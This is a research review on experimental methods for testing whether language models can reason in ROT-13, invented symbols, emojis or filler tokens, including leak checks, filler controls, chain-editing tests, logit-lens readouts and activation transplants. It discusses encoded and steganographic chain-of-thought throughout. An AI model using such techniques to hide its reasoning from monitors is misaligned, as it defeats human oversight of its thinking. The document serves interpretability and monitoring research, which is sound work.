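### Checking what the model wrote

A program can decode each reply and look up both the original and the decoded words in a dictionary. Checking one word at a time is unreliable because some words are English either way. In ROT-13, *one* becomes *bar* and *or* becomes *be*. It is safer to check which version of a whole sentence contains more English words.

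High average compliance can hide a leaked answer. If a chain has 100 words in ROT-13 followed by "so it's nine" in English, its compliance is 97%, but the three English words contain the answer. The experimenter should therefore treat any plain-text conclusion or number (including digits) as a leak, and report how many replies have no leaks.

Deleting leaked plain words before the model gives its answer doesn't fully fix a partial leak, because the model had already read those words when it wrote the rest of its reasoning. Suppose it writes "that makes nine" in English and then uses *avar*, the cipher word for "nine", in the next sentence. Deleting the English leaves a ciphered copy of a result that the model worked out in plain text.

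Blocking forbidden tokens while the model writes avoids this. At each step, the experimenter sets the probability of those tokens to zero, which requires access to the model's output probabilities. This works well when the permitted symbols are easy to list, but less well for ROT-13, which uses the same letters as English, so a token like *bar* could be English or ciphertext. Blocking the tokens for common English words would stop most leaks but also block a few correctly ciphered words.

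The next check is whether the text decodes into reasoning. With generated arithmetic, a program can do most of this check because every intermediate value is known. It can search the decoded text for these values (−805, −27, 1,836, −1,901 and 133 in the earlier example), spelled out in words. A chain that decodes to nonsense counts as filler that the model wrote itself, and one that only restates the question counts as a repeated question. If half the chains are like that, the ciphered score is an average over different conditions.

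Clean replies may come from easier questions, so comparing their accuracy with that of leaky replies can be misleading. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, found a similar problem with length. For one small Qwen3 model, the correlation between a chain's length and its accuracy was −0.25, which makes long reasoning look harmful. The correlation almost disappeared when they compared chains for the same question that followed the same plan, because the model had written more when an attempt was difficult. An experimenter can use the same approach by sampling each question several times and comparing clean and leaky replies to the same question.

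### Extra tokens and broken words

Filler of the same length roughly controls for the extra tokens in ciphered text, but not for the cipher breaking familiar words into pieces that mean nothing on their own.

The experimenter could test how much of the loss comes from breaking up words by having the model reason in ordinary English with a space between the letters, as in "t h r e e". If accuracy falls almost as far as it does with ROT-13, the broken words are the main problem, and a cipher that swaps whole words for other whole words might do much better.

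The additional tokens could also raise the score, though in plain reasoning length by itself seems to do little. Wang and Reid sampled chains from 25 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and paired shorter chains with ones at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer chains were 0.5 points less accurate. Across five versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, they were 1.9 points more accurate. Where longer chains did better, they contained more checking of results, while extra explanation made no difference.

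In a second experiment, Wang and Reid rewrote chains in a short and a long form, replaced every number with a placeholder and had a model finish the problem. The long form helped, usually by a few points, and meaningless filler of the same length gave none of that benefit. However, the models had at most 32 billion parameters, and some larger models do gain from filler. The chains were also all in readable English, and a model reading its own ROT-13 may need the extra positions just to reassemble the words, so the matched filler run is still necessary.

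### Ciphered text about something else

Writing a dot also takes almost no work, while writing ROT-13 takes up part of every forward pass. Having the model encode an unrelated passage controls for this difference. None of the studies reviewed here ran that control, so the case for it is only theoretical.

In the apple problem, the prompt could supply a passage about the history of glass. The model would read the question about the apples, copy the passage out in ROT-13 and then answer. The length, the broken words and the work of encoding would be much the same as in ciphered reasoning, but the text would contain nothing about the apples.

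Someone should compare ciphered reasoning with filler if they only want the best score, and with the encoded passage if they want to know whether the model can reason in ROT-13.

Copying text is easier than composing it, so the control may understate how hard it is to write in cipher. A harder version has the model solve a different problem in ROT-13 before it answers the real one, but the model may then give the answer to the wrong problem. It makes sense to run both versions and to decode the control text to check whether it includes work on the real problem.

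In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) applied a similar control to the input. They replaced a share of the words in a prompt with unrelated words. In the reversible version, a word always got the same replacement, so every *love* became *today*. In the irreversible version, they drew a new random replacement each time the word appeared. Both prompts look equally garbled, but a model can decode only the reversible one.

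Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each received 20 solved examples from each of four datasets. They scored higher with the reversible version of the code than with the irreversible one in 13 of the 16 comparisons, by up to 9.5 points. Llama 3.1 8B judged whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative with 72.3% accuracy in the reversible version and 64.7% in the irreversible one. The garbled text was part of the question, so this is evidence about reading a code rather than reasoning in one. But the irreversible version would make good filler, because it would look like ciphered reasoning and contain nothing to decode. An experimenter could take a model's ROT-13 reasoning, replace each letter with a random one and supply the result before the answer.

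### Reading a cipher and reasoning in one

Tests of whether a model can decode a message are easier to find than tests of ciphered reasoning, but they measure a different skill. A model reasoning in cipher has to decode its earlier steps, work out the next one and encode it, without the plain-text notes that a model decoding a message can often make.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found that GPT-4 decoded text much better when it wrote down each decoded letter. They gave it seven-letter strings in 25 shift ciphers, which work like ROT-13 but move each letter by 1 to 25 places. When GPT-4 had to answer directly, it got none right at most shifts. When it wrote down the decoded letters one by one, it averaged 32%. When it went through the same steps but wrote a star in place of each decoded letter, it scored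 about the same as when it answered directly, even if the prompt told it to think of the letter without writing it. A model that can decode only by writing plain letters would get little use out of notes it wrote in cipher.

GPT-4 did much better at a shift of 13 than at nearby shifts, although 13 is the furthest a letter can move when counting the shorter way around the alphabet. ROT-13 is by far the most common shift on the internet, so the model had probably memorised part of it. A good result with ROT-13 may therefore not extend to other ciphers. Running ROT-12 as well would show how much of the result depends on memorisation.

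GPT-4 also guessed when decoding. With common words in ROT-13, it got 70 of 100 right, but in 55 of those 70 cases it had written down the wrong letters and then corrected them to a likely word in its answer. With nonsense strings, it got 26 right. Guessing from context is less useful for the intermediate results in a calculation, since *four* and *five* fit equally well into most sentences. A decoding test on ordinary prose can therefore overstate how well a model will recover its own numbers.

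In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of ciphers by encoding 262 short texts, such as invented passport details, in nine ways. They gave 18 models three solved examples per problem and counted an answer as correct only if every character matched. The table gives results for six of the models on four of the ciphers. In the Vigenère cipher, a keyword changes the shift from letter to letter.

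| Model | ROT-13 | Reversed text | Letters swapped in pairs | Vigenère |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.2% | 63.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3% | 10.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| o1 | 59.9% | 14.9% | 32.1% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 32.4% | 28.5% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 26.5% | 15.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones are much stronger, but the differences between the table's columns are still useful. They show that a model's skill with one cipher is a poor predictor of its skill with another, even when the second looks simple to a person.

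The scoring is also stricter than ciphered reasoning requires. The texts average 134 characters, so if errors fall independently, a model that gets 32.4% of them perfectly right gets about 99.2% of the characters right. A chain of thought could still be usable at that error rate, as long as the errors did not fall in a number. But DeepSeek-R1 and o1 are reasoning models, so they may have needed a long chain of thought in plain language to decode the message.

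*Base64Bench* comes closer to testing the skill that ciphered reasoning needs, because its models had to encode and decode base64 without reasoning or tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so perfectly in 75.9% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 73.7% and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, in 65.8%. These models can evidently convert base64 without writing any steps, at least when that is the only task, but ciphered reasoning also requires them to solve a problem at the same time.

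### Rhymes, numbers and emojis

A one-week project from 2026, done for a training course in AI safety research, measured how well Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 reason when restricted to rhyme, short words, a small vocabulary or only numbers. The questions came from Greenblatt's generated arithmetic and from MorehopQA, which requires a model to chain several facts together. The project applied the numbers-only rule just to MorehopQA, since numbers are a natural way to reason about arithmetic.

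The project set direct answers at 0 and plain reasoning at 100, so its scale shows the recovered share as a percentage. It deleted any text that broke the rule and scored the resulting answers. As explained above, deleting the text does not remove its influence on what the model wrote next.

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both did better than when answering directly under every restriction except numbers only, which brought no improvement. The two models differed in how well they coped with the restrictions, and the researchers could not explain why. When reasoning in numbers, the models often gave an intermediate number as their final answer. Some of the numbers may have helped, but the gain may have been lost at this last step. A clearer marker for the final answer could prevent that.

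The project also had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, solve GSM8K problems while reasoning only in emojis. In one version, the experimenters blocked all non-emoji tokens. The model did better when reasoning in emojis than when answering directly, and blocking made almost no difference, so the occasional plain words in the unblocked version probably didn't cause the improvement. In a few chains the emojis seemed to represent the problem, but there was little evidence that such chains were common or that they led to correct answers more often than chains that looked meaningless.

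The project's explanation is that writing almost any text lets the model do more computation, but following the rule uses up some of it. The project also notes that the instruction to reason may help by itself. Because no condition had the models write filler of the same length, the results can't separate the effects of the extra tokens, the instruction and the content.

Other experiments suggest roughly what that condition would have shown. In Baherwani and colleagues' experiment on very similar arithmetic, Opus 4.5 scored 45.8% when answering directly and 53.5% when it wrote the word "pause" repeatedly. If plain reasoning solves nearly all of these problems, that gain is about 14 on the project's scale, and the gain from counting to 100 would be about 21. For GPT-5.2, based on Greenblatt's figures, the gain is only about 2 from counting and about 11 from ten copies of the question. Extra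 tokens are therefore a fairly weak explanation for any large gain on arithmetic, especially for GPT-5.2.

The emoji result is also odd, because meaningless emojis seemed to help a model with seven billion parameters, whereas filler did not help weaker models with maths in Greenblatt's tests. The direct prompt may have been unusually awkward for the model, and some of the working may also have ended up in the answer. The experimenters had to discard replies in which they could not tell the reasoning from the answer, and they measured the reported gain before doing so.

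Unlike a cipher, these restrictions, such as requiring rhymes or short words, leave words with their normal meanings, so the model can read its own notes without decoding them. A small vocabulary limits what the model can write down, while ROT-13 can express everything but makes each word harder to write and read. The results show that a model can follow a demanding rule about form and still do better than when it answers directly, but not that it can use an intermediate result written in code.

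### An invented vocabulary

Ramji and colleagues tested a code, in which models learned to reason in new symbols, and also included a kind of filler. In the main version, the model wrote up to 128 symbols, chosen from a set of 64, before its reply. During part of the training, the model could see a written solution while it produced the symbols, but it had to answer from the question and the symbols alone, so the solution could help only through the symbols.

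The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. HotpotQA consists of questions that combine several facts, and its score gives partial credit.

| Version | MATH-500 | Average tokens on MATH-500 | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4% | 1,205 | 51.1 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6% | 142 | 49.0 |
| Trained on answers without reasoning | 85.8% | 394 | 51.3 |
| Symbols, before reinforcement learning | 88.0% | 173 | 53.7 |
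| Symbols, after reinforcement learning | 90.8% | 144 | 58.8 |
| Plain reasoning, after reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 | 58.1 |

The model in the first row uses 1,205 tokens on a maths problem, so it is writing out its working, although Ramji and colleagues describe this row as direct answering. The comparison therefore has no true direct answers, and the table can't be used to calculate an uplift or a recovered share.

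It does allow a comparison with filler. After full training, the model scored 12.2 points higher on MATH-500 with the symbols than with pause tokens. The gap was already 9.4 points before reinforcement learning. But the pause tokens are a weak baseline, since the model scored lower with them than the original model did. Ramji and colleagues cite earlier findings that models rarely learn to use pauses unless they saw them in pretraining.

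Their tests with vocabularies of 1 to 512 symbols provide a better baseline. A model with only one symbol can vary only how many times it writes it, so its chain is filler from a model trained the same way. Scores rose as the vocabulary grew, then levelled off or fell slightly. On HotpotQA, they rose almost steadily from 1 symbol to 64. The order of the symbols also mattered, since shuffling them before the model replied lowered the MATH-500 score from 90.6% to 82.8%. More room to compute would not explain why having different symbols to choose from helps, so at least part of the gain seems to come from the information the symbols carry.

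However, the restriction to symbols ends when the reply begins, and the reply can contain ordinary reasoning. Asked about a triangle with sides of 13, 14 and 15, the model wrote its symbols and then explained that half the perimeter is 21, the area is 84 and the height is 2 × 84 ÷ 14 = 12. On problems from the 2025 AIME, outputs averaged 3,438 tokens. At most 128 of these can have been symbols, so on average more than 3,300 were ordinary text. The symbols may have helped the model plan a solution that it then worked out in ordinary text. Requiring only the answer after the symbols would have settled this.

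In the training runs that showed no lasting gain from filler, Baherwani and colleagues also tried something similar to a cipher without supplying a code. They told Qwen3-235B in the prompt that it could "reason in an encoded manner" through its choice and order of filler tokens. One version allowed only random numbers. On 10,000 test problems, the trained model scored 73.2% with direct answers, 73.6% with random numbers supplied by the experimenters and 73.3% with random numbers it wrote itself. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

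If the model had invented a useful code, it should have done better with its own numbers than with the supplied ones. But the training gave it little reason to invent one, because it adjusted the probabilities of the answer tokens directly and those of the filler only as a side effect. With the invented symbols, Qwen3-8B scored 82.0% on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning without the written solutions, slightly below the original model. Together, the two results suggest that allowing a model to use a code is not enough to make it develop one.

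Training can also make a model's reasoning harder to read without anyone asking for a code. Ramji and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which became more accurate even though its chains of thought mixed languages. Without scores for direct answers and matched filler, this result does not show whether the hard-to-read parts improved its answers. The model had also learned those languages in pretraining, unlike text in ROT-13.

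### Which conditions each study ran

The table covers the studies that compared accuracy across conditions.

| Study | Direct answer | Filler | Encoded or restricted reasoning | Plain reasoning | What it cannot exclude or settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhakar and colleagues | Yes | Stars in place of letters | No, the cipher was in the question | Yes | Whether GPT-4 could use ciphered steps of its own |
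| Restricted-reasoning project | Yes | Repeated prompts only, in a separate test | Rhymes, short words, small vocabulary, numbers, emojis | Yes | That extra tokens or the instruction to reason caused the gain |
| Ramji and colleagues | No, the model wrote out its working | Pause tokens and a one-symbol vocabulary | Invented symbols | Yes | That plain working in the reply caused part of the gain |
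| Baherwani and colleagues, trained model | Yes | Supplied random numbers | Random numbers, with permission to encode | No | Whether better training would have produced a code |
| Wang and Reid, rewritten chains | No | Yes, matched in length | No | Yes, in short and long forms | Whether the result holds for text in cipher |

The emoji run lacks a filler condition, but one would be easy to add. The experimenters already had a way to block every token except emojis. If they blocked all but one emoji, the model would have to write a row of identical symbols, and they could stop it when the row was as long as its ordinary emoji reasoning. The prompt, the model and the questions would stay the same, so any difference in accuracy would come from the model's freedom to choose which emojis to write.

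## Testing whether the answer depends on the ciphered text

Ciphered reasoning could beat every filler even if the model didn't use the results it wrote down. The instruction to reason might have caused the gain, or ciphered text might allow more hidden computation than dots or numbers do.

A model can also depend on its written reasoning without scoring much better for it. On LogiQA, the model that Lanham and colleagues tested gained only one point from writing out its reasoning, yet cutting that reasoning short changed its answers more than on any other test except AQuA. Many of those changes must have been from right to wrong, or from one wrong answer to another. Dependence therefore has to be tested separately from accuracy.

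An experimenter can test this by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with unciphered reasoning in 2023. If the cipher is reversible, the experimenter can decode the chain of thought, edit it in English and encode it again.

### One ciphered chain, changed four ways

In the look-up problem described earlier, ten look-ups lead from 7 to 4. Suppose the model writes the nine numbers in between in ROT-13:

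*gjryir guerr rvtugrra svir avar sbhegrra bar fvkgrra ryrira*

The numbers are 12, 3, 18, 5, 9, 14, 1, 16 and 11. The model must then answer immediately, so it only has to look up 11. Suppose the table in the question also pairs 13 with 6 and 15 with 10.

| Change | End of the text | Answer if the model relies on the text | Answer if it has solved the problem silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | … *fvkgrra ryrira* | 4 | 4 |
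| Cut after three numbers | *gjryir guerr rvtugrra* | Usually wrong | 4 |
| Eleven becomes thirteen | … *fvkgrra guvegrra* | 6 | 4 |
| Chain from another question about the same table | … *svsgrra* (fifteen) | 10 | 4 |
| Same steps, reworded | … *nsgre fvkgrra pbzrf ryrira* (after sixteen comes eleven) | 4 | 4 |

The columns separate the two cases only if the model can't do ten look-ups without writing them out. GPT-6 Astra can, so it might answer 4 in every row even if it normally relies on its notes. Testing a model like that requires a longer chain.

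The text also has to stop before it states the answer, or the model can copy it. Real chains repeat themselves a lot. Fang and Marks print one about the capital of the state where the US president of 1905 was born, and the decoded text names the answer, Albany, five times.

### Cutting the chain short

Lanham and colleagues cut each chain of thought short after every sentence in turn and asked the model to answer from what remained. Removing the whole chain changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA, but fewer than 10% on OpenBookQA and the two ARC tests. On AQuA, the model seldom settled on its final answer before the last two sentences of the chain.

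The result also depended on model size. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues suspected that the larger model could often answer confidently without reasoning. A finding that one model depends on its ciphered text may therefore not hold for its successor.

One weakness of cutting text is that it removes positions along with content. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B to reason about two maths questions in a row, penalising anything in the first piece of reasoning that bore on the second question. The model got 96.5% of the second questions right, and deleting the first piece of reasoning lowered this to 94.4%. Putting a single random token in place of the deleted text restored the score completely, so the drop came from leaving the position empty, not from losing hidden information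 about the second question.

A test that cuts part of a ciphered chain should also replace the missing part, in a second run, with random letters that take up the same number of tokens. If this padding restores the accuracy, the missing text helped only by adding tokens.

### Changing one value

In their second experiment, Lanham and colleagues had another model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, then let the original model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The other model changed the 24% to 20%, and the original model went on to calculate 6% instead of 7.2%. The options did not include 6%, and the model chose 4.67%. The eight tests ranked in almost the same order as when the researchers cut the chains.

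A mistake is more informative if using it would lead to a specific wrong answer. In the look-up chain, an answer of 6 is strong evidence that the model read *guvegrra* as thirteen and used it, because nothing else would lead to 6. An answer of 9 would show only that the change confused the model. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) provides some evidence of this kind for encoded reasoning. It reports that altering code words in a trained model's reasoning lowered its accuracy.

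Suppose an experimenter alters 500 chains (these numbers are invented). The answer follows the change in 300 cases, stays the same in 120, and becomes something else in 80. Before concluding that the model ignored its text in the 120 unchanged cases, the experimenter should compare them with the model's direct answers to the same questions. If the model gets 24% of the 500 questions right when it answers directly, we would expect it to solve 120 of them without writing out its reasoning.

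The model should also have no chance to recover from the tampering. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tampered with the reasoning of nine open models on problems that all nine could solve. They inserted wrong steps, false facts, Wikipedia paragraphs and the openings of unrelated chains of thought, then let the model continue. Most models still reached the right answer in most attempts. The two strongest stayed above 99% on a test with up to five wrong steps in a row. To recover, a model typically wrote "Wait", then found the error or returned to the problem.

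These models clearly read the altered text, since they objected to it, so their unchanged answers are no evidence that they ignored it. This is why the model in the look-up example has to answer immediately after the edit.

Changing a value in a ciphered chain means changing every copy of it, and the decoded chain about the president contains "New York" nine times. It would be easier to stop the chain once it has named the state, replace the few mentions up to that point with "Ohio", and see whether the model answers Columbus.

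A tokeniser may split *ryrira* into different pieces from the ones the model wrote. Decoding and re-encoding an unedited chain, then feeding it back, measures how much damage the procedure does by itself.

### Borrowing another question's chain

A ciphered chain of reasoning from another question works well as filler. It is about as long as the model's own chain, its words are broken up in the same way, and it decodes to sensible text, but that text is about a different problem. If the model does just as well with the borrowed chain as with its own, the content of its own chain wasn't helping.

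A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because a borrowed chain can lead the model to the wrong answer on questions it would have got right by answering directly. This would show that the model uses the text, but the size of the drop would overstate how much its own chain had helped. The result is easier to interpret when both questions use the same table, because an answer of 10 then means that the model looked up fifteen, the value from the borrowed chain.

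Lanham and colleagues didn't try this. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) did something related by training models on grade-school maths problems with reasoning swapped between unrelated problems. The models never wrote a valid chain, yet they answered 82% of the problems correctly when these resembled the training set. The paper warns that an invalid chain doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the network. Still, the result means that training on written reasoning doesn't by itself make a model use what it writes. A model fine-tuned to write ROT-13 might likewise have learned to produce the text without using it to reach the answer, so swapping chains at test time is worth doing even when the decoded reasoning looks good.

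### Rewording

Rewording tests whether the text's ordinary meaning is enough for the model to reach its answer. A model could in principle hide information in its choice of words or punctuation, and rewording would destroy that information. Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the beginning of each chain of thought without seeing the question, then let the original model finish. Accuracy barely changed on almost all of the tests.

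Von Recum and colleagues tampered with models' reasoning in seven ways and found that rewording lowered accuracy the most consistently, even though the content stayed the same. The paraphrases had removed expressions of doubt, which appear in about 15% of sentences in untouched reasoning but in only 7% to 8% of sentences around a paraphrase. The models then continued in the same confident style, and several wrote chains about 60% shorter when the rewording came early.

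A drop in accuracy after rewording doesn't prove that the original wording carried a secret code. A fair paraphrase of a ciphered chain would keep roughly the same length and all of its hesitations, including every *jnvg* (wait).

Rewording the ciphered text would also correct its spelling. Typos are common in the ROT-13 text that Fang and Marks studied, though they don't seem to affect accuracy. An experimenter can correct only the typos in one run and reword the text in another. If the corrections alone lower the score, the apparent mistakes may help the model answer and are worth investigating.

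### What the ROT-13 model shows

Fang and Marks trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B on about 85,500 responses in which a program had converted the reasoning to ROT-13. They tested it on 50 questions like the one about the president. The decoded reasoning usually named the right person and state, and the model gave the right capital for 72% of the questions.

According to an appendix, correct answers were more strongly associated with naming the state than with naming the person. This is expected if the model looks up the capital from the state it wrote, but also if it already knew the state and used that knowledge for both the text and the answer.

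Errors in the answer key would also produce some of the reported pattern, whatever the model was doing. At least eight of the 50 listed answers are wrong. Ken Kesey was born in Colorado, not Oregon, and Ralph Bunche in Michigan, not Georgia. Elizabeth Blackwell, who appears twice under New York, was born in England. A chain that correctly gives Kesey, Colorado and Denver gets credit for the person but not for the state or the capital, so the state and the answer are marked wrong together. The 72% figure may therefore be too low.

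Fang and Marks studied how to decode hidden reasoning, not whether it helps. They didn't alter the reasoning chains to see whether the answers changed. They also report no score for direct answers or filler tokens, so the 72% doesn't show how much the hidden reasoning helped.

### Reading the network's internal states

The main tool was the logit lens, which takes the model's state at an earlier layer and turns it into scores for the next token, using the step normally applied to the last layer's state. The scores show roughly what the model would write if it skipped the remaining layers.

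The lens showed the English words behind the ROT-13 most clearly around layer 58 of 80 and produced mostly noise at layer 40. A small language model could turn the lens output from the later layers back into readable paragraphs without being given the cipher.

At layer 60, the readouts for the question about the president contain fragments of "McKinley", Roosevelt's predecessor, whom the ciphered text never mentions. But "Albany" first appears only a few words before the text gives it as the capital, well after the model has written that the state is New York. That fits a model working step by step, though it is a single example. The lens also shows only the strongest token at each point, so a weaker trace of the answer could have been there from the start.

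Fang and Marks also built *probes* to detect individual concepts. For Sally Ride, they recorded the model's internal state as it read her name in plain English, then subtracted its average state on random words. The model's state resembled this probe most closely at her name in the ciphered text, *Fnyyl Evqr*. The effect was strongest around layer 20, far earlier than with the logit lens.

So the network's internal representations of ciphered and plain text are similar. This may be partly because training taught the model to encode reasoning it had originally written in English, and adjusted only a small number of parameters. Fang and Marks note that a model that developed its own code through reinforcement learning might not represent its reasoning in English internally.

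### What the dots contain

The same tool works on filler, which has no text to decode. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to add the atomic numbers of two elements, with ten dots before the answer. The first number was easiest to read at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the atomic numbers but failed to add them.

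Adding filler also shifted the model's attention. Without filler, the position that produces the answer directed up to 15.8% of its attention to the question, at layer 40. With filler, this fell to between 3% and 4%, while the filler dots received 13% to 18%. The dots in turn attended to the question, so they seem to pass information from the question to the answer position.

None of this proves that the model needs what the dots contain, so Brauer and colleagues tested that with *transplants*. At each token and layer, a transformer stores values that it uses, through attention, when it processes later tokens. A transplant replaces some of these values with those from a run on a different question.

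They paired questions such as "the age at which Mozart died plus 93" with questions that added the same number to a different fact, then copied only the values stored at 100 dots from the second question to the first. This raised the second question's answer from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. In 13% of cases it ranked first, so the model gave it as the answer to the first question.

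On the systems of equations, the other question's answer rose from about 236th place to 15th, but came first in only 6.4% of cases. The model's answer changed in 34.7% of cases, so the transplant mostly damaged the calculation instead of replacing it. The rise in rank is better evidence than the changed answers, because damage alone would not be expected to favour that specific number.

Another experiment used the logit lens to choose which filler positions to transplant. With 50 dots on the atomic-number task, the first number was readable at 12 of the 53 positions. Transplanting only those 12 had 93% of the effect of transplanting all 53. Transplanting the other 41 had little effect and never made the model switch to the other question's answer. In this experiment, at least, the model used the values that were readable with the lens.

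### Information a model may not use

The results from Baherwani and colleagues are more ambiguous. They studied Qwen3-235B on counting variables in code, where animal names work much better as filler than Fibonacci numbers. They trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answer from the model's internal states at the filler tokens. At layer 75, the classifiers were right 70.0% of the time with animal names and 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing. But they caution that the classifiers may be detecting information that the model doesn't use.

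They also used patching, the same kind of operation as a transplant. In a run with Fibonacci numbers, they overwrote the states at the filler tokens with states from a run with animal names, one layer at a time. This recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy at layers up to 30, about half at layer 50, and none from layer 70 onwards.

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit originates in the early layers. I would put less weight on the earliest of these results, since

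patching at layer 0 is nearly the same as swapping the words themselves. The decline after layer 30 is more informative. It suggests that the answer position reads what it needs from the filler somewhere between layers 30 and 70. The experiment also compares two kinds of filler, not two questions, so it can't show whether the filler tokens hold anything specific to the question. On multiplication, as described earlier, the gain for this model survived even when the filler couldn't attend to the question at all.

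Transplanting internal states between questions gives stronger evidence, but it needs controls. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) took internal states from runs with written reasoning and inserted them into runs without it, on 32 short word problems. This moved the model's output towards its output with reasoning. States from a different question also did this, but less strongly. Some of the effect was therefore not specific to the question, and may have been a general shift into a reasoning style.

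*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) suggests how large such side effects can be. It transplanted states from one run into another within written reasoning on a counting task, then measured how often the model continued as in the run that supplied them. This happened 38.3 percentage points more often with the transplant than when the model's own states were put back, but only 16.0 points more often than with a random disturbance of the same size. The disturbance alone therefore accounted for more than half of the apparent effect. Both figures are very uncertain because there were only ten test inputs.

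A different kind of patching tests whether a state contains enough information to produce the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) saves the state at every token of a written chain of thought, inserts each one at the end of a prompt that calls for a direct answer, and checks whether the model now gets the question right. An experimenter could do the same with states saved while a model writes in ROT-13. Success would show that the answer, or something close to it, was available at that point in the chain, but not that the model used it in the original run.

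### A transplant for ciphered text

Copying the method of Brauer and colleagues exactly would not show whether the answer depends on the ciphered text. Their dots were identical in both questions, so a transplant could carry over only hidden results. Ciphered chains differ from question to question, so a transplant would carry over the written numbers along with any hidden work, and we could not tell which had changed the answer.

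The test keeps the ciphered text the same and changes only the question. Question A is the look-up question that starts from 7, and its answer is 4. Question B uses the same table but starts from another number, and its answer is 10.

1. Give the model question B followed by the ciphered chain that belongs to question A, and save the values stored at the positions of the chain.
2. Give it question A with the same chain, and overwrite the stored values at those positions with the saved ones.
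3. Make the model answer at once.

Both runs contain the same ciphered words. If 10 rises sharply among the possible answers, the positions of the chain must have held information about question B that isn't in the words. That would be hidden computation like that which Brauer and colleagues found in the dots. To test the words themselves, the experimenter only has to change *ryrira* to *guvegrra*, as before.

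| Changing the last number moves the answer to 6 | Transplant under unchanged text moves the answer towards 10 | Most likely source of a gain over direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The written results |
| No | Yes | Hidden computation, as with filler |
| Yes | Yes | Both |
| No | No | The instruction to reason, or work done outside the chain |

The "no" for the transplant is the least certain entry in the first row, because a chain that doesn't fit question B might stop the model from working on B silently. Repeating the transplant with an unrelated ciphered passage would show whether it does. If 10 rises under the unrelated passage but not under the chain from question A, the model can compute silently while it reads cipher, and that chain was interfering.

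The logit lens is an easier first check. As described earlier, when DeepSeek V3 reasoned in English, each value appeared in the lens just before the model wrote it, but when it wrote filler, the values were spread across the dots. If the values in a ciphered chain appear one by one, just before their encoded words, the model is probably treating the chain like ordinary reasoning. If later values are already readable while the model is still encoding the first, it is probably working ahead.

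*SCIT* (2026), a test designed for models that reason in internal states instead of words, suggests some useful checks. It replaces the stored values for the reasoning alone, the prompt alone, and both together with values from another question. Replacing both should produce the other question's answer, and if it doesn't, the procedure is faulty. It also varies how much of the reasoning it replaces, to test whether the last token alone produces the effect. The comparison should also include the model's own states and random disturbances.

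Complete switches to the other answer will probably be rare. At the 6.4% rate that Brauer and colleagues found on the equations, 400 pairs of questions would yield about 26 switches, so the change in the answer's rank is a more sensitive measure. The two questions in each pair also need to have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

The experiment needs an open-weights model that can write a cipher fluently, and none of the studies reviewed here ran it on such a model. Training one should be feasible, since Fang and Marks taught a 70-billion-parameter model ROT-13 in about 25 hours on five GPUs.
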